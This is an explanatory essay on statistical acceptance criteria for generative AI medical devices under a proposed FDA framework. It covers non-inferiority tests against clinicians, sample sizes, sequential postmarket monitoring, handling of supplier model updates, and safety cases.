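Many of these outputs have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing devices with clinicians. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible benchmarks, a panel of clinicians "whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" and "a median clinician in practice". The device might then need to perform "as well as, or better than" the reference clinician, a phrase Digital Health Insights quotes from the FDA.

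No finite sample can show that two failure rates are exactly equal. Testers therefore fix a *margin*, δ, which is the largest shortfall they would tolerate, and run a *non-inferiority* test. With p_A for the assistant's failure rate and p_D for the doctor's, the hypotheses are

null: p_A − p_D ≥ δ; alternative: p_A − p_D < δ.

The burden of proof is still on the assistant, which passes only if the upper 95% bound on the difference is below the margin, δ. But the limit is now p_D + δ, which depends on how well the doctors do, rather than a fixed number.

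Suppose the assistant and a group of doctors answer the same 1,000 questions, one doctor to a question, and graders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Let b be the number of questions on which only the assistant fails, and c the number on which only the doctor fails. The estimated difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The table gives invented results for a hard set of questions and an easy one, with a margin of two percentage points.

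| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's failures | 80 (8%) | 10 (1%) |
| Assistant's failures | 70 (7%) | 35 (3.5%) |
| Only the assistant fails (b) | 40 | 30 |
| Only the doctor fails (c) | 50 | 5 |
| Difference | −1.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Upper 95% bound on the difference | +0.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Non-inferiority, margin of 2 points | Passes | Fails |
| Absolute limit of 5% | Fails | Passes |

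The two criteria lead to opposite decisions on both sets of questions. An absolute limit of 5% would reject an assistant that does slightly better on the hard questions than the doctors it would replace. On the easy questions, the same limit would accept an assistant that fails three and a half times as often as those doctors.

Whether the assistant is compared with a single doctor or a panel matters as much as the margin. If three doctors each fail on 8% of questions, independently, their majority fails on only 1.8%. An assistant that fails on 7% is then slightly better than each doctor but about five points worse than the panel. Real doctors share some mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller. If the testers define the panel's consensus as correct, the panel's failure rate is zero, and they are back to setting an absolute limit on how often the assistant may disagree with it.

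According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, such as a late specialist review or none at all. An assistant a little worse than a doctor could help a patient who would otherwise wait three weeks for an appointment. But "better than nothing" is an easy standard to meet, and it stops being fair once a clinic cuts its doctors' hours because it has the assistant. When doctors would use the device themselves, the test may need to measure how the doctor and device perform together.

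Grading errors make it easier for an inferior assistant to pass a non-inferiority test. If a judge's error rates are the same for both sides of the comparison, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the judge's J. With a J of 0.6, a true shortfall of 3 points is measured as 1.8, which is inside the two-point margin.

The comparison also takes more data. If disagreements are as common as on the hard questions, an assistant exactly as good as the doctors would pass the 1,000-question test about 68% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 1,900 questions. If both give dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, and the margin is another one in 1,000, a 90% chance of passing would take about 17,000 questions, each also answered by a doctor. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes. Innolitics proposes using a language-model judge to measure the error rate, with doctors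 checking a subsample. This could work for common failures but not for ones this rare.

### More than 500 comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some of the paper's ideas come from academics who want to license clinical AI as states license doctors. Innolitics names a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel among the proposals the FDA cites. A doctor's licence never depends on a single exam. New doctors also work under supervision and undergo later re-evaluation, either of which can catch what the exam missed.

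The analogy works best for the supervised stage, which samples real work. It is weakest for the exam, which assumes that a person who answers its questions well will also have related abilities it doesn't test. A language model can answer most of the questions well and still miss something that almost every doctor would catch.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby, makes a related objection in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to test performance on defined tasks without implying that a system has general or human-like competence. Its members include device makers and model developers, who would like lighter rules, but on this point its request is more statistically sound than the FDA's term, because a failure rate applies only to a particular task and population. The Chamber also asks for objective criteria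 for placing a device on the grid, because two companies could now place similar devices differently. It warns that sudden jumps in requirements would lead companies to design around the boundaries.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers to be responsible for safety and performance because they say makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is true of the model and its safeguards, but a maker in another state has no sample of this clinic's patients, so somebody at the clinic still has to check the assistant there. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, called for oversight in proportion to risk. Some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks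 Legal Concerns*.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) makes the most basic criticism. In medical device engineering, acceptance criteria come from *design inputs*, the written requirements for what the product must do. The FDA acknowledges that generative devices produce varied outputs and may keep changing, but it does not discuss how a company should write requirements for them. Lenz thinks this question should arguably have come before the discussion of risk and assessment.

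The gap is serious. A company could follow every rule in the paper, fix its criterion in advance, hire independent graders, and still choose a pass mark of 80% because its competitors had. Fixing the criterion early prevents the company from lowering it later, but the company can still set it too low at the start. A comparison with doctors fills part of the gap because it provides a number from outside the company. Somebody still has to choose how much worse than doctors the system may perform, and justify that margin by the harm the extra failures would do.

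### Less evidence before release, more after it

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after release. Innolitics argues strongly for this, because a study before release measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this.

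If companies are allowed lighter testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterward, the monitoring has to be mandatory, or the public would be worse off than now. Healthcare Dive reports that the device makers' association AdvaMed, commenting on an earlier FDA request, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring AI devices.

Wilson Sonsini lists three kinds of monitoring in the paper: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift in the inputs or the model. All three involve checking the data repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. A clinic that tested all its data so far for a change at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches would have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. If it kept testing forever, a false alarm would be certain.

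A *sequential test* lets the clinic check the results after every answer. Suppose the company has claimed a failure rate of at most 1%, and the clinic wants to know quickly whether the true rate is 5%. Doctors review random answers one at a time and keep a running score that starts at 1. Each unacceptable answer multiplies the score by 0.05/0.01, or 5, because such an answer is five times as likely at the higher rate. Each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The clinic raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

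If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1,

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, since otherwise the game would pay out more than it took in on average. The risk of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 5% however often the clinic looks. Two failures among the first seven answers would set off the alarm, as would three among the first 47.

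After a long good spell, this test is slow to raise an alarm, because the score has sunk far below 1 and has to climb back. The clinic can start a fresh test each month, which allows at most one false alarm every 20 months on average. *CUSUM*, an older method from factory quality control, restarts the score whenever it falls below 1.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the failures do. Suppose the FDA let the company show a failure rate below 5% instead of 1%, cutting the clean cases needed before release from 299 to 59. The assistant gives 500 answers a day, and doctors review 20 of them. If its true failure rate is 5%, the sequential test takes about 90 reviewed answers on average, or four to five days, and by then a little over 100 patients have had an unacceptable answer. That may be tolerable if the answers are clumsy or incomplete.

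The same kind of test is too slow for dangerous advice. If the company claims a rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 0.3%, the test needs about 2,600 reviewed answers. That takes more than four months, during which about 200 patients would get dangerous advice. Having a judge screen every answer and doctors read the flagged ones would be much faster, but only for failures the judge can recognise. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring, and how to evaluate them.

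### When the supplier changes the model

Most companies that make such devices will build on a model that another company controls and may update. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the FDA is considering for handling changes. The device maker might only have to record some changes in its own quality system, while others might need the FDA's approval first. A middle option is a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the FDA agrees in advance which changes a company may make and how it must test them, much as it did for IDx-DR.

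A plan like that helps only if the device maker knows that the model has changed. The maker can write notice periods into its contract or pay for a fixed version. It can also run the same few hundred questions every night and compare the results, as Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024. Some answers will differ from night to night even with the same model, so the maker first has to measure that variation. The FDA also suggests a voluntary confidential file in which model developers would describe their models and commit to announcing updates, but it notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

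Nightly questions can detect a change, but to clear the new version the device maker needs fresh questions and a new acceptance test. The paper's phrase for this is re-benchmarking "against the same capabilities". But if each version only has to come within two points of the one before, five updates could add almost ten points to the failure rate without any version failing its test. Drug researchers call this *biocreep*. Comparing every version with the original standard prevents it. If a language model does the grading, its version has to stay fixed too.

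### Governments, banks and frontier developers

Other institutions rely more on process than on a number. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's 2025 technical standard for AI tells government agencies to define their test criteria and decide how they will measure coverage, but it lets each agency set its own pass marks. Auditors can see and check those choices, but two agencies could follow the standard and accept very different failure rates.

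In 2011, US bank regulators issued influential guidance on models used for lending, trading and other decisions. Bank staff who had not built a model were to challenge its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The last step works well for loans, because borrowers eventually repay or default and nobody has to grade the prediction. A generated answer to a patient's question rarely has such a clear outcome. The patient may recover even if the advice was bad, and the clinic may never hear from her again. Banks that deploy chatbots have the same problem, so they lose the comparison with outcomes, which is the best part of their method.

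Developers of the most capable models face risks that samples of ordinary use rarely reveal, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. Some of them now write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Nuclear and railway engineers have written them for decades. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a review both before a model moves from research to staff use and before it is released.

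In a safety case, test results are one part of the evidence, and this can reduce the number of test cases a strict claim needs. Suppose the clinic wants to show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 gives a patient dangerous advice. Testing the whole system directly takes about 3,000 answers, none of them dangerous, for 95% confidence. The clinic could instead show that the assistant writes dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of answers and that a separate filter misses fewer than 10% of those, which together put the rate below 0.1%. To keep 95% confidence overall, each step can have a 2.5% risk of error. The first step then takes 368 answers with no dangerous advice, and the second takes 36 dangerous answers, all caught by the filter, for a total of about 400 cases.

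The saving depends on the assumption that the filter would catch dangerous answers to real patients as often as it caught the 36 in its test. If the clinic took those 36 from old complaints, a new kind of mistake might get past both the assistant and the filter. Unlike a test score alone, a written safety case at least states this assumption, so a reviewer can challenge it.

Reviewers still need a standard for judging a safety case. An acceptance criterion specifies before testing which results mean rejection. Without one, whoever writes a safety case can respond to a bad result by adding a safeguard and extending the argument, and both the writers and the reviewers may work for a company that wants to release the model. A developer can reduce this risk by writing down, before the tests, which findings would make it hold back the model, and by giving the decision to someone who does not report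 to the team that built it.
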